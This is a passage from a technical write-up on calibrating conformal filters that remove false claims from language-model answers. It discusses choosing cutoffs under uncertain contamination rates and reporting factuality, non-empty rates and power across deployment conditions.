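| 10% | 28 | 105 |
| 20% | 37 | 77 |
| 30% | 46 | 73 |

The quiz app's developers should assume 10% contamination and accept that the app will miss its target if the rate turns out to be 30%. The medical service should assume the worst case of 30%, even though it is unlikely.

Operators who distrust such probabilities can minimise the worst-case loss instead. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) discusses the contrast between minimising expected loss and maximising worst-case utility. For the quiz app, assuming 20% contamination gives the lowest worst-case loss, 61. Assuming 30% gives a loss of 65 in the bad case, because the empty answers it adds outweigh the false answers it prevents. The cutoff that protects the target in the worst case can therefore differ from the one that best protects readers' interests.

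The weak point of this policy is its inputs. The operator has to decide how heavily to weigh errors against empty answers, and readers who bear the errors may disagree with that choice. Attackers also don't follow fixed probabilities, and may adapt to a lenient filter. The formula also counts an answer with one trivial claim as a success, which matters most for long responses. An operator could instead use Chen and colleagues' measure of sufficient correctness, and count an answer as empty if it no longer contains enough information to resolve the question.

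An operator who picks the target with the lowest loss may end up without any fixed level of reliability. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps the coverage guarantee for classifiers and minimises the user's loss subject to it. For a filter, the operator could similarly set a minimum target first and use the losses only to choose among stricter ones. The operator should compare targets on data separate from the final calibration set, because choosing a cutoff by its results on that set would undermine the guarantee.

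### What to report for a chosen level

Whatever the policy, others can judge the result only if they see how one fixed cutoff performs under several conditions. The example below shows this, in percent, for the model's filter calibrated for 10% false claims at a 90% target.

| False claims in deployment | Response-level factuality | Non-empty rate | Factuality among non-empty responses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
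| 5% | 95 | 92 | 94 | 23 |
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 89 | 23 |
| 20% | 81 | 89 | 79 | 23 |
| 30% | 73 | 88 | 69 | 23 |
| 20%, half of them scoring like true claims | 71 | 91 | 69 | 23 |

The last row has fewer false claims than the row above it but slightly lower factuality, so a contamination rate alone is not enough. A report should also state how the researchers made or collected the false claims, whether the rate counts claims or responses, how many calibration responses there were, and whether the figures pool all answers or average the shares from separate splits.

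For real systems, the table needs more rows. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* recommends treating settings such as temperature and quantization as part of the experimental design. An operator who expects to compress the model later can test the same cutoff on the compressed version before release and add the results.
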